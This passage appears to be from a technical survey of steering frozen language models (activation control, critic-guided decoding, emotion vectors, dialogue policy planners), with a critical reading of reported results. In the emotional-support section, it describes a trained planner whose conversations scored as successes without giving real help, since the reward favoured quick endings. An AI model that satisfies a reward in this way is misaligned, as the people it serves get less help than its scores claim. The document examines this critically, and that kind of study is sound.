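In the earlier example, the base model gave "fine", "wonderful" and "awful" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising the score of "wonderful" by 1 gives an approximate divergence of 0.105 by this formula, while the exact value is 0.122. Raising it by 3 gives 0.95, while the exact value is 0.78. The approximation is therefore reliable only for gentle steering, as Entesari and colleagues acknowledge, and a total divergence of 48 over a reply is not obviously gentle.

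The same approximation can set a steering vector's strength. Poupart and colleagues choose how much divergence to allow, ε, and solve for the strength that would produce it. Strength grows with the square root of ε, so allowing four times the divergence doubles the strength. In their grid, setting ε to 0.1 produced a measured divergence of 0.097.

### Dialogue Action Tokens

Dialogue Action Tokens uses imitation, regression and reward together. The steered model was Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chatbot from Meta. Before each turn, the policy network reads an activation of 4,096 numbers and outputs 64 numbers. The matrix W expands these 64 numbers into two artificial tokens of 4,096 numbers each, which go in front of the conversation. Because of W, the reward training only has to search a space of 64 numbers instead of 8,192.

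Two random tokens at the front of the prompt are likely to disturb the model's writing, so Li and colleagues begin training with a step they call self-cloning. They record conversations held by the unsteered model, then train the policy network and W together, by imitation, so that the steered model gives a high probability to what the unsteered model wrote. The network learns to output tokens that leave the model writing normally, though it gains no skill from this step. Small changes to those tokens then give usable variations.

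Self-cloning worked best with the tokens at the front of the prompt, where it recovered the original model's score of 3.24 on the social test described below. It scored 2.72 with the tokens at the very end of the prompt, and only 1.67 with them between the scene description and the conversation. In early trials, using more than two tokens could also make the language worse. Li and colleagues report that self-cloning is not strictly necessary, since a W built from the main directions of variation in the model's own token embeddings also works.

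For the reward stage, they froze W and collected 10,000 practice conversations of three rounds each. The network added random noise to its 64 numbers at every turn, so that the recordings would show the effects of small changes to them. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, scored the conversations. All later training used only these recordings, which is what "offline" means in reinforcement learning. Offline training uses far fewer resources than practising live, but the network can't test what it has learned in new conversations and correct it.

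The training itself uses two networks. The actor is the policy network. The critic, Q, takes a state and an action and predicts the total reward from there on. It learns by regression towards the target

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the actor would take there. Suppose the judge scores only the finished conversation, gives it 3.5, and γ is 0.9. The critic's target for the third turn is 3.5. Once it predicts that correctly, its target for the second turn is 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15, and then for the first turn 2.84. In this way a score given at the end works its way back to the opening move.

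The actor then follows the critic. Because its action is a list of continuous numbers, training can compute how the critic's prediction would change if each number went up a little, and adjust the actor's weights to move the numbers that way:

∇J = E[ ∇_a Q(s, a) · ∇π(s) ]

This is also a policy gradient, but the critic supplies a direction for improvement, whereas the asking-and-advising example relied on trying actions and seeing which did well. Neither the actor's gradient nor the critic's regression has to pass through the language model.

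The critic can be badly wrong about actions that nobody tried, and the actor will move towards any action whose reward the critic overestimates. Li and colleagues used TD3+BC, an algorithm that Fujimoto and Gu published in 2021, partly to reduce this problem. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions. BC stands for behaviour cloning, an extra term that penalises the actor for moving far from the recorded actions. The frozen weights, the small action space and the cloning term limit drift in place of a KL penalty on the text itself.

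The researchers made training easier by keeping the self-cloned network fixed and training a second small network to add a correction to its output. They also rescaled the activations that this second network received, because some of the raw values are extreme. Once the recordings had been made, the reward stage took under ten minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers then discarded the critic and kept the actor.

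### Did it surpass GPT-4?

The test used Sotopia, a platform on which two language models play characters with personalities, secrets and private goals in 450 social scenarios. GPT-4 judged each conversation on seven dimensions, including whether the character achieved its goal, kept its secrets and maintained the relationship. The network was trained only with an unsteered Llama-2 as its partner, so the conversations with Llama-3 tested whether the training would also work with a different partner.

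| Model playing the character | Llama-2 partner | Llama-3 partner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unsteered | 3.24 ± 0.14 | 3.25 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-2, self-cloned | 3.24 ± 0.15 | 3.29 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-2, steered | 3.59 ± 0.13 | 3.73 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 3.53 ± 0.14 | 3.65 ± 0.12 |

The figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the steered model surpasses GPT-4. The margins are 68% intervals, or roughly one standard error on each side. If the scores are independent, the gap between the steered model and GPT-4 has a standard error of about 0.19, but the gap is only 0.06 with one partner and 0.08 with the other. Two equally good models would show gaps at least that large most of the time.

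The improvement over the unsteered model is more convincing. It is 0.35 with the Llama-2 partner and 0.48 with the Llama-3 partner, or 1.8 and 2.4 standard errors. So a small network probably did raise a seven-billion-weight model to about the level of GPT-4 on this test, which is striking even if the steered model didn't overtake GPT-4.

It is less clear what the score measures. In one scenario, two roommates, Isabelle and Donovan, must divide three books, two hats and a ball, each aiming for the most points. The unsteered Donovan is dismissive, calls the items "just stuff", and offers Isabelle the books and hats if he can have the ball. The steered Donovan is more courteous and discusses what each item is worth. Li and colleagues report that both characters came closer to their goals in the steered version. In that version, however, the two agree on how many points each item is worth but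 never decide who gets what. The judge's score seems to reflect the manner of the negotiation at least as much as its outcome. This is not a failure for a method of steering style, but it suggests that the name "social capability" overstates what the score measures.

Language models played both the partner and the judge in training and testing, which apparently drew on the same 450 scenarios. Training with GPT-3.5 as the judge and testing with GPT-4 gives some protection against a network that has merely learned one judge's preferences, though two models from the same company may share many of them. The gain with Llama-3 is evidence against the simplest kind of overfitting, which is to a single simulated partner. Li and colleagues say that conclusions about conversations with people would need further tests. They also assume a stable reward that takes few resources to obtain, and describe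 creating one as the real challenge.

### Control without a trained network

Two methods from 2026 steer a frozen model without training any network. One is Activation-LQR, which Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) present in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. It calculates the steering from the base model's weights and is named after the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering since 1960.

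The method starts with a direction v at each layer, which is the usual difference between average activations on two sets of texts, for example toxic and harmless ones. The dot product v · h measures how strongly the trait is present in the current activation h, and the developer sets a target β* for it. The method must then determine how strongly to steer at each layer, given that every later layer will transform whatever it adds.

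A transformer layer is a complicated function, but near a typical activation a matrix A describes fairly well how small changes to its input affect its output. If δ is the deviation from the target at one layer and c is the correction, the deviation at the next layer is approximately Aδ + c. The regulator finds the corrections that minimise

Σ ( q · ‖δ‖² + r · ‖c‖² )

over all the layers, where q is the price of missing the target and r the price of interfering. The calculation runs backwards from the last layer and gives a matrix K for each one. As the simplest case, take one layer, one number and q = r. If the layer passes deviations on unchanged, the best correction removes half of the deviation. If the layer doubles them, the best correction is twice as large.

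When the model writes, the program adds the correction at every layer for each new token:

h′ = h + (β* − v · h) · Kv

K and v are fixed, so Kv is a fixed direction and only the number in brackets changes with the text. This has the same form as h + α(s) · v, where a policy network sets the strength of the steering vector, except that here a subtraction sets it. The push is strong when the activation is far from the target, disappears at the target, and reverses beyond it.

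The method calculates K once and reuses it for every text, which makes sense only if A is similar from one text to another. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 such matrices per layer in a model with two billion weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity was about 0.8 in the early and late layers but only about 0.5 in the middle ones, even for texts on related topics. The approximation is therefore rough in the middle layers, and the method relies on measuring the activation again at each layer to correct the errors.

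In tests on prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, steering cut the toxic share of Llama-3-8B's continuations from 5.1% to 0.1% without lowering its score on a general knowledge test. The reduction was about 23-fold for Gemma-2-2B, whose text also became noticeably less predictable, and only fivefold for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. Steering for truthfulness raised a 32-billion-weight model's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55 to 85, but its general knowledge score fell from 83 to 75.

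The benefit of the elaborate calculation is less certain. Skifstad and colleagues also built a simpler controller that tracks the same target without using A, and tuned both methods across a range of strengths on especially toxic prompts. When each had reduced Llama-3.2-1B's toxic output to about 1%, the full method's text was more varied, scoring 0.48 for distinct word pairs against 0.40. On Gemma-2-9B, at a similar level of toxicity, the simpler controller's text was more varied, scoring 0.63 against 0.56. The direct feedback from the activation seems to account for much of the benefit.

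The method of Entesari and colleagues needs only a reward, whereas Activation-LQR needs a target that a developer can express as a direction in the activations. The method keeps a separate steering vector for every token position in the reply, all starting at zero. In each round, the model writes 16 complete drafts and the reward model scores them. If a draft scores above the average of the other 15, the update moves the vector at each position towards the output vector of the token the draft used there. If it scores below that average, the update moves the vector away. The penalty also pulls all the vectors back towards zero. After 16 rounds, the program returns the best of the 256 drafts. For larger models, it ran 32 rounds of 32 drafts.

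This method also uses the policy gradient, but applies it directly to the steering vectors. Nothing learned on one prompt carries over to the next, and the vector for the fifth token is the same whatever the first four tokens were. With the same number of drafts, the method found higher-scoring replies than plain sampling on all four models that answered open-ended questions, for example 9.29 against 8.70 on the smallest. The same reward model guided the search and scored the replies, so these results show that the search works, but not necessarily that people would prefer the replies. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether an answer is correct, the method led by 3.6 and 2.2 percentage points on two models and tied on the third.

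The search takes more time and memory than plain sampling to produce the same number of drafts. On the smallest model, it took 49 seconds per prompt, compared with 24 for plain sampling, and used nearly three times as much memory. Plain sampling could have produced about 500 drafts in those 49 seconds. Dialogue Action Tokens needed 30,000 steered replies for its practice conversations, but only once. A search of this kind, at 256 drafts per prompt, generates that many after about 117 prompts.

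## Can it make a model's text express a chosen emotion?

A policy network can push a model's text towards a chosen emotion, at least as measured by classifiers, but human readers notice much less of a difference. If the base model follows instructions well, asking for the emotion in the prompt works about as well as steering.

### Sentiment, emotion and intensity

Papers on emotional text often merge three different targets. Sentiment is whether a text is positive or negative. A named emotion is more specific, since fear, anger and disgust are all negative but a ghost story calls for fear. Intensity is how strongly the text expresses the emotion, as in the difference between "pleased" and "overjoyed".

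Researchers usually measure sentiment with a classifier trained on reviews or tweets, and report the share of texts it labels with the intended sentiment. For named emotions, they use a classifier with more categories or ask people to pick the emotion from a list. For intensity, they ask people to rank the texts or have a language model score each one out of 100.

People agree less about a text's emotion when they have to make finer distinctions. In *Adapting a Language Model for Controlled Affective Text Generation* (Goswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2020), two graduate students judged machine-written snippets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.54 when choosing among four options, 0.42 when choosing among eight emotions, and 0.23 when ranking texts by intensity. With agreement that low on intensity, there is barely a shared standard for judging whether a steering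 method has produced the intended level.

A classifier gives every text a score, which hides this disagreement. It can also miss whose emotion the text describes. "I'm sorry you were so frightened" is about fear but expresses sympathy. A classifier that responds mainly to emotional words may also reward repeating them. When Goswamy and colleagues set an older system, AffectLM, to high anger, its text ended in "hate hate hate hate hate".

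### CriticControl

*Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces CriticControl, which uses a critic as its policy network. Given an unfinished text, the critic predicts the reward that the finished text will earn.

The critic trains on many continuations from the frozen base model, which generates them at a setting that makes unlikely words more common so that the texts vary. A classifier scores each finished text for positivity, and the critic learns to predict that score from every point in the text, like the critic in Dialogue Action Tokens.

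When the system writes, the program takes the ten most probable next tokens and changes the probability of each:

p′(w) = p(w) · V(x, w) / V(x)

V(x) is the critic's prediction for the text so far, and V(x, w) is its prediction once w is added. The formula is Bayes' rule. If V were exactly the probability that the text will turn out positive, p′(w) would be the probability of w given that the text turns out positive.

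Suppose a review begins "The film starts slowly", the critic's prediction is 0.4, and the base model is considering two words:

| Next word | Base model | Critic's prediction with it | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| and | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The critic favours "but" here because praise is likely to follow, even though the word itself isn't positive. After "The film starts brilliantly", it would presumably disfavour the same word. A list of cheerful words can't account for this difference in context.

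For the sentiment test, Kim and colleagues took the first eight tokens of each of 2,500 positive and negative IMDB film reviews and tried to get a positive continuation. The base model was a GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on film reviews and then frozen. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower (more fluent) when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. GeDi, one of the rival methods, reweights tokens by comparing a language model trained on positive reviews with one trained on negative reviews.

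| | Positive, by classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 57% | 11.9 |
| GeDi | 84% | 38.9 |
| CriticControl | 90% | 13.0 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same reward | 94% | 13.4 |

By these figures, the critic performs nearly as well as fine-tuning and loses almost no fluency. But readers who compared 200 pairs of texts found CriticControl's more positive than plain GPT-2's in 41% of pairs and less positive in 36%. That 5-point lead could easily be chance, and it is far below the lead of about 33 points (90% versus 57%) expected if the readers had agreed with the classifier.

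Kim and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to choose between two positive texts. That might explain the tie with GeDi, where readers preferred each method in 35% of pairs. It doesn't explain the result against plain GPT-2, because the classifier labeled 43% of GPT-2's texts negative. A more likely reason is that the same kind of classifier, trained on IMDB reviews, both supplied the reward and measured the result. The critic may have learned what that classifier labels positive, which only partly overlaps with what people consider positive.

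Kim and colleagues used the method to control topic as well as sentiment, training a critic on seven topics such as space and religion. Human judges found 89% of the resulting texts on topic, and 73% even when the topic was not in the critic's training data. A critic that took the name of an emotion as input might generalise in a similar way, but they didn't test this.

### PiLM

As a language model writes, it stores a set of vectors for each earlier token and uses them to compute the next one. *Plug-in Language Model* (Yang, Ma and Cheng, 2024) introduced PiLM, which steers the text by changing these vectors. PiLM has a slow version and a fast one.

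The slow version pauses every ten tokens. The base model drafts 100 possible continuations of ten tokens each, and a sentiment classifier scores them. The reward also includes a small penalty for high perplexity. The policy gradient then gives the direction in which to move the stored vectors h so that high-reward drafts become more likely:

h̃ = h + α · ∇R̄

where R̄ is the average reward of the drafts and α the step size. After two rounds of this, the model writes its next ten tokens from h̃. That means drafting 2,000 tokens for every ten it keeps. Writing 50 tokens took 21.4 seconds, compared with 1.4 for plain GPT-2.

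The fast version replaces the search with a policy network, which Yang and colleagues call the Controller. They recorded the vectors before and after each change the search made, then trained a two-layer network by regression to predict the changed vector from the original. The search used a reward, but the network was trained only on the recorded vectors. Writing with the Controller requires no drafts or gradients, so 50 tokens take 2.2 seconds.

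Looking several tokens ahead made the text more fluent. When the search considered only the next token, every text passed the sentiment test, but perplexity reached 125. When it considered five tokens, 95% passed and perplexity was 12.9.

In the main test, GPT-2 continued each of 15 short openings three times per sentiment, for 45 texts per sentiment. PPLM is an earlier method that adjusts the model's internal state by following a classifier's gradient.

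| | Positive when wanted | Negative when wanted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 45% | 55% | 11.1 |
| PPLM | 79% | 58% | 14.5 |
| PiLM, slow version | 99% | 97% | 13.9 |
| PiLM, Controller | 93% | 98% | 13.7 |

The reward came from a classifier trained on tweets, and the test used a different one, trained on Yelp reviews, so the method couldn't do well just by learning one classifier's quirks. In this respect, the design is sounder than CriticControl's.

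Readers saw little difference between the slow version and PPLM. The slow version matched the wanted sentiment better in 34% of pairs and worse in 33%, although the classifier scored PPLM 20 points lower on positive texts and 39 lower on negative ones. The Controller did better against PPLM, winning 42% of pairs and losing 32%. It is odd that the Controller beat PPLM more clearly than the search it imitates did, but with samples this small, the difference may be luck.

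The Controller also copied the search less well on a larger model. With Llama-2-7B, the slow search produced negative text 88% of the time when asked, compared with 53% for the Controller and 43% for the unsteered model. On positive text, the search and the Controller were close, at 95% and 91%.

### Word lists and fixed vectors

Neither CriticControl nor PiLM was tested on named emotions. Goswamy and colleagues had tried eight of them in 2020 without training a policy network. They used a list of about 10,000 words that people had rated from 0 to 1 for how strongly each expresses joy, fear and so on. A user picks an emotion and an intensity, and at every step the program adjusts GPT-2's internal state to reduce

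− log Σ p(w) · g(i_w)

where i_w is the rated intensity of word w and g is a bell curve centred on the intensity the user chose. A setting of 0.6 therefore favours moderately emotional words over extreme ones. The program also applies a KL penalty.

The students who judged the results identified the intended emotion in 36% of texts at an intensity of 0.4, 34% at 0.6 and 28% at 1.0. Guessing among eight emotions would give 12.5%, so the method had some effect, but raising the intensity did not make the emotion easier to recognise.

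Fixed steering vectors have since largely replaced word lists. *From Rational Answers to Emotional Resonance* (2025) adds an emotion vector at every layer. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) instead steers at a single early layer, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. Stronger steering generally raised a classifier's score for the intended emotion there too.

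*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes EmoVec, a method that adds a vector for the chosen emotion at the model's last layer. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios for each of eight emotions and used half of them to build the vectors. For each scenario, the base model wrote a neutral reply and an emotional one, and the researchers subtracted the neutral reply's average activations from the emotional reply's.

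In the next step of their published recipe, they average these differences over all the scenarios for an emotion, then subtract that average from each difference to remove whatever is specific to the task. This is strange, because the average is what the scenarios have in common, which is where one would expect to find the emotion. If joy moved the activations by 5 units in the same direction every time, the subtraction would leave nothing of it. The finished vectors do raise emotion scores, so perhaps the code differs from the formulas. It may also be that some replies were more joyful than others, and that this variation was enough to recover the direction.

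Yong and colleagues tested the vectors on the other half of the scenarios, with GPT-4o marking the replies. These are the averages for a seven-billion-weight model:

| Steering strength | Emotion score | Same meaning as the unsteered reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 76.8 |

The unsteered score is already high because the scenarios tend to evoke the emotion. The 100 in the top row comes from comparing each reply with itself, so the table overstates the loss of meaning at low strengths. Two unsteered replies to the same question would also differ somewhat, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the drop to 90.6 comes from steering. The further fall to 76.8 at the highest strength is harder to explain by such ordinary variation.

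The averages also hide some uneven results. As steering strength increased, the score for disgust in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 51 to 62, fell to 54, and then rose to 63, although Yong and colleagues describe the relationship between strength and score as monotonic. Trust in their largest model scored 77 both without steering and at full strength.

EmoVec acts just before the output, so it favours the same words in nearly every context. In one of Yong and colleagues' examples, the steered reply uses more words like "exhausting" and "empty". EmoVec with a fixed strength resembles the 2020 word list in this respect, but its words come from the model's activations instead of human ratings. CriticControl, by contrast, can make "but" more likely in one sentence and less likely in the next.

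### Aiming for a set amount

Most of these methods push an attribute as far as the chosen strength allows. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, aim for a particular score instead. Their system, Pre-Control, trains a four-layer network V that reads the base model's last-layer activation h and predicts the score of the finished text. At each token the program moves h to bring that prediction closer to the target τ:

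h′ = h − α · ∇(V(h) − τ)²

If the network predicts a score of 0.8 and the target is 0.5, the update lowers the score, whereas a method that only maximises the score would raise it further. The network responds to context, as CriticControl's critic does, but the user sets the target.

Zhang and colleagues tested qualities such as helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, not emotions. They scored each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and a reply succeeded only if all five scores matched the target exactly. On prompts where the unsteered model had missed the target, Pre-Control succeeded between 6.6% and 30.7% of the time in the main tests. In one typical case with general questions, it succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 5.4% for stating the target scores in the prompt. The total error over the five scores fell only from 2.19 without steering to 2.16. Its best result was on programming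 questions, where it succeeded 30.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% for stating the scores in the prompt, and the error fell from 2.95 to 1.95.

*C3TG* sets intensities for emotions. It first combines the token probabilities of several language models, each fine-tuned for one attribute. Classifiers then score the draft, and a language model turns the largest errors into instructions for rewriting it, such as adding humour while keeping the joy. Scoring and rewriting happen up to three times. Accuracy on short everyday stories was 65% with no rewriting, 74% after one round, 86% after two and 90% for the full system.

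They also asked for conflicting combinations, such as fear at 0.7 with joy at 1.0. C3TG missed the targets by 0.08 on average, while a written prompt missed by 0.19. Attributes they hadn't asked to change also shifted, by 0.16 with C3TG and 0.25 with the prompt. C3TG has an advantage on any test that scores texts in a similar way, because classifier scores guide its rewriting. Even so, scoring a draft and then correcting it is a sensible way to reach a numerical target, and a single instruction can't do this.

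### What does the network add if the emotion is already known?

For a single emotion and a model that follows instructions, it adds very little. Yang and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama-2-7B a one-line prompt asking for positive or negative text:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Positive when wanted | Negative when wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 97% | 95% |
| Prompt and slow PiLM | 100% | 98% |
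| Prompt and Controller | 96% | 99% |

If this test used 45 texts per sentiment, as the main one did, each of these differences is one or two texts. Li, Yang and colleagues got similar results with a wider set of attributes. On the everyday stories, a prompt reached 89.5% accuracy and C3TG reached 90.4%, though the gap grew to more than five points on longer creative writing. The models in both tests date from 2023, and later models generally follow instructions better, so a network has even less to add.

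Yang and colleagues reply that prompting becomes difficult when a developer can't put the objective into words. This is true of some objectives, but "sound sad" is easy to state. Their method made a large difference only to models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and prompting works poorly on those models.

A stronger argument for a network is that the right amount of emotion depends on the situation, even once the emotion is chosen. A sad story may need restraint in one paragraph and open grief in another. EmoVec has an optional adapter, a small trained network that reads the scenario and sets the steering strength relative to the length of the activation. With the adapter, EmoVec counts as a policy network by the three-part test. On 500 counselling questions, it raised the emotional richness of a seven-billion-weight model's replies from 66 to 79, as scored by a language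 model, and their professionalism hardly changed. Yong and colleagues report that ablations confirm the value of adaptive scaling, but the counselling test compares the adapter only with no steering. Isolating the effect of adaptive strength on counselling replies would require human readers to compare the adapter with the same vector at a well-chosen fixed strength and with a good prompt.

### Emotion representations inside models

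Emotion vectors work only if the model's activations contain something that corresponds to emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They identified 171 representations of emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation, according to a critique of their work, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026). These representations followed the emotional tone of the conversation, and changing them altered the model's behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions", meaning that they affect behaviour somewhat as emotions affect people, and leave aside whether the model feels anything.

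An emotion setting may therefore affect more than tone. For example, a developer who strengthens desperation to make a character's speech more gripping could also change what the model decides to do. Based on the same finding, the Luo Lab at Stanford suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention could be useful for language models.

Critics dispute how much the finding shows about emotion itself. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* points out that emotions in animals reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, whereas Claude's representations change its output without any such reorganisation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model trained to predict human writing needs a concept of fear to write about a frightened character or understand a frightened user. Changing that concept would then change the text whether or not the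 model has fear of its own.

This matters in practice because the same vector could make the model write about fear, treat the user as afraid, or speak as if it were afraid itself. *From Rational Answers to Emotional Resonance* gives an example of the last. Asked how it felt when it first tasted something, the unsteered model began its reply with "As a large language model, I don't have". With an emotion vector added, it gave an emotional answer instead, so the steering changed what the model claimed about itself as well as its tone.

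## Can it choose how to respond to a person's emotions?

A policy network can learn when to question, reassure or advise someone, and in simulated conversations its choices succeed more often than a plain prompt does. The evidence from people is more limited and comes mostly from raters who compared conversations. They didn't always prefer the network's replies.

### Why this takes planning

In one ESConv case, a patient who has read an email about cutting costs expects to lose their job. Asking a question first can make later advice more useful, as with the student whose school had closed.

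Making text cheerful is simpler because a classifier can score each reply separately, whereas emotional support is scored over the whole conversation. Suppose each turn scores −0.1, except that the last scores 0.7 if the patient feels better. A helper who asks, reassures and then advises finishes in three turns, for a total of −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.5. A helper who advises too early and has to recover might need six turns, for a total of 0.2. The first reply scores −0.1 in both cases, so a network trained only on the next turn's score couldn't distinguish between them.

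### PPDPP

Those numbers follow the reward scheme of PPDPP (Plug-and-Play Dialogue Policy Planner), the network that Deng and colleagues built to choose support strategies. PPDPP is a version of RoBERTa, a language model suited to classification, and is much smaller than GPT-3.5, which writes the replies. Besides Question and Providing Suggestions, its options are reflecting the patient's feelings, paraphrasing their situation, reassuring them, self-disclosure, giving facts, and a catch-all whose instruction is just to chat. GPT-3.5 must carry out each instruction in one short sentence.

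The network first learns by imitation from 1,040 ESConv conversations with strategy labels. It then practices in 1,000 conversations in which GPT-3.5 plays both the therapist and the patient. Only the kind of problem, the emotion and the patient's opening description in these conversations come from ESConv.

After every turn, GPT-3.5 also acts as judge. It picks one of four statements about the patient, which the program converts into numbers:

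| Judge's answer | Value |
|---|---|
| The patient feels worse | −1.0 |
| The patient feels the same | −0.5 |
| The patient feels better, but the issue remains | 0.5 |
| The issue has been solved | 1.0 |

The program asks ten times and averages the answers. If seven answers are "better", two are "solved" and one is "the same", the average is (3.5 + 2 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.5. A conversation succeeds once the average reaches 0.5, and that average becomes the reward for the last turn. Each earlier turn gets −0.1, and a conversation that hasn't succeeded after eight turns fails. The policy gradient then adjusts the network.

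GPT-3.5 judges how the patient in a transcript is feeling more reliably when it is asked ten times. On 50 practice conversations, its answers matched human labels with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) of 93.4, compared with 88.2 when it was asked once.

Deng and colleagues tested the network on 130 more cases, again with GPT-3.5 in all three roles. Ask-an-Expert, one of the competing methods, has a second language model work out how the patient feels, why, and what the therapist should do.

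| Emotional support | Successes out of 130 | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 100 | 76.9% | 5.10 |
| Ask-an-Expert | 104 | 80.0% | 4.76 |
| PPDPP, imitation only | 95 | 73.1% | 5.24 |
| PPDPP, practice only | 109 | 83.8% | 4.68 |
| PPDPP, imitation then practice | 110 | 84.6% | 4.56 |

The full method succeeded in ten more conversations than plain prompting, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of results were independent. The comparison may be more precise than that because both methods faced the same cases, but the gain is modest either way. When in use, the full method needs about a quarter as much prompt text per conversation as Ask-an-Expert.

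Imitation contributed almost nothing. By itself it did worse than using no network, and the full method had only one fewer success without it. Deng and colleagues suggest that emotional problems are too varied for imitation to work, since each needs its own sequence of strategies. Their tutoring test, in which every exercise involved translating the same kind of English sentence into Italian, supports this. Imitation alone raised success there from 69.0% to 79.6%, and practice then raised it to 84.1%. Imitation may also have helped less with emotional support because the human helpers in ESConv presumably weren't trying to finish within eight turns.

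### What counted as success?

A conversation counts as a success once its score reaches the value assigned to "feels better", so it can pass while the judge still answers that the issue remains. For example, with the patient who feared losing their job, PPDPP chose to acknowledge the patient's feelings, then reassure them, then provide suggestions. The reply to the last instruction included a promise to "find ways to cope" but no specific suggestions. The patient answered that they were ready to work on it, and the conversation ended as a success after three turns.

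With Ask-an-Expert, the same case took seven turns, but the therapist explained how to start practising mindfulness by setting aside a few minutes a day, sitting quietly and focusing on the breath. A patient might well prefer that conversation. The reward scheme subtracts 0.1 for each turn, so this conversation, with four more turns, would need a much higher final score to match the shorter one.

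Three annotators compared PPDPP with its rivals on a random sample of 100 dialogues from the support and negotiation tests. These are the results for support against Ask-an-Expert, with ties making up the rest:

| Which assistant was better at | PPDPP | Ask-an-Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | 31% | 15% |
| Comforting | 14% | 27% |
| Giving suggestions | 52% | 12% |
| Overall | 34% | 24% |

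The lead on suggestions is too large to be due to chance, but the overall lead might not be. The raters' preference for Ask-an-Expert on comforting is consistent with the reward, which is higher when the conversation reaches an outcome quickly. Deng and colleagues reply that a support system should explore and solve the problem as well as convey empathy. That is reasonable, but a developer who wanted a comforting companion would need a different reward.

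The human raters also didn't compare PPDPP with plain prompting of GPT-3.5. They preferred PPDPP overall to two other methods, by 30% to 11% and by 29% to 22%. The gain over plain prompting, from 100 successes to 110, therefore rests entirely on GPT-3.5's judgement of its conversations with itself.

Deng and colleagues checked the simulated patient and its counterparts in the other tasks. Two annotators compared the simulator's side of whole conversations with what people had written in the original datasets. They found the simulator more natural in 36% of pairs and less natural in 18%. This shows that the simulator's lines sound natural, but not that three sentences of reassurance would calm a frightened person.

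### A better price and fewer deals

The negotiation test shows more plainly how a reward can improve one outcome at the expense of another. PPDPP played a buyer on 188 Craigslist items, with 11 bargaining moves to choose from. The buyer's gain is

(deal price − list price) / (buyer's target price − list price)

so paying the list price scores 0 and reaching the target scores 1. A failed negotiation also scores 0. Dividing the average gain by the share of deals gives the gain per completed deal:

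| Bargaining | Deals reached | Average gain | Gain per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 38.3% | 0.159 | 0.41 |
| PPDPP, imitation only | 66.5% | 0.228 | 0.34 |
| PPDPP, imitation then practice | 61.2% | 0.338 | 0.55 |

Practice raised the average gain by about half but led to ten fewer deals. Deng and colleagues point out that a seller is less willing to agree when the buyer pushes for the best price.

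In one conversation, PPDPP was trying to buy a mattress listed at $150 for $135. It asked for a lower price, then chose three times in a row to disagree with the seller's offer. The seller came down to $145, then $140, then $137.50, which PPDPP accepted. The move-picking network of 2018 had also learned to hold out against a simulated partner, and real people got annoyed with it. No person bargained with PPDPP, but annotators who read the transcripts preferred it to all three rivals, though narrowly in one case (27% to 21%).

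### Rehearsing the conversation first

PPDPP does its trial and error during training, but a search method can do it during the conversation by simulating how different strategies would turn out. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, NRPA-GD, named after an older search algorithm called nested rollout policy adaptation.

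NRPA-GD gives each strategy a weight and turns the weights into probabilities. A language model then plays both helper and patient through to the end of an imagined conversation, while the program draws the strategies at random from those probabilities. A solved conversation scores 1, minus 0.001 for each turn. After each rehearsal, the program goes through the best conversation found so far and updates the weights π for every strategy a it contains:

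π(a) ← π(a) + α · (1 − P(a)), and for every other strategy π(a′) ← π(a′) − α · P(a′)

P is the current probability and α is the step size. With eight equally likely strategies and α = 1, one step raises the chosen strategy's probability from 12.5% to 28%. This is the same as the imitation update, except that the best rehearsal replaces the human example. The deeper version of the method runs searches inside a larger search, for up to 10 × 10 = 100 rehearsals.

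NRPA-GD's weights are temporary, and the published formulas give each strategy a single weight regardless of what the patient has written. The weights can reflect that questions tend to help, but not that a question should come before a suggestion. Only the saved conversation preserves the order of the strategies. By the three-part test, NRPA-GD is therefore an alternative to a policy network.

It succeeded in all 130 of the ESConv test cases, compared with 110 for PPDPP. But the patient in these tests is also simulated, so the search can try out strategies on much the same patient before replying. PPDPP also trained with a simulated patient, but on other cases. A helper talking to a real person can't find out in advance how that person will react to each possible reply.

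The search is also slow. The reported run time for support conversations was 287 seconds for the simple version and 1,033 for the deeper one. Even if those times cover a whole conversation, the deeper version would make the patient wait several minutes for each reply. A model with only 0.6 billion weights also couldn't complete the emotional support task, although Wang and colleagues report that it can surpass ChatGPT with this method.

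### User portraits

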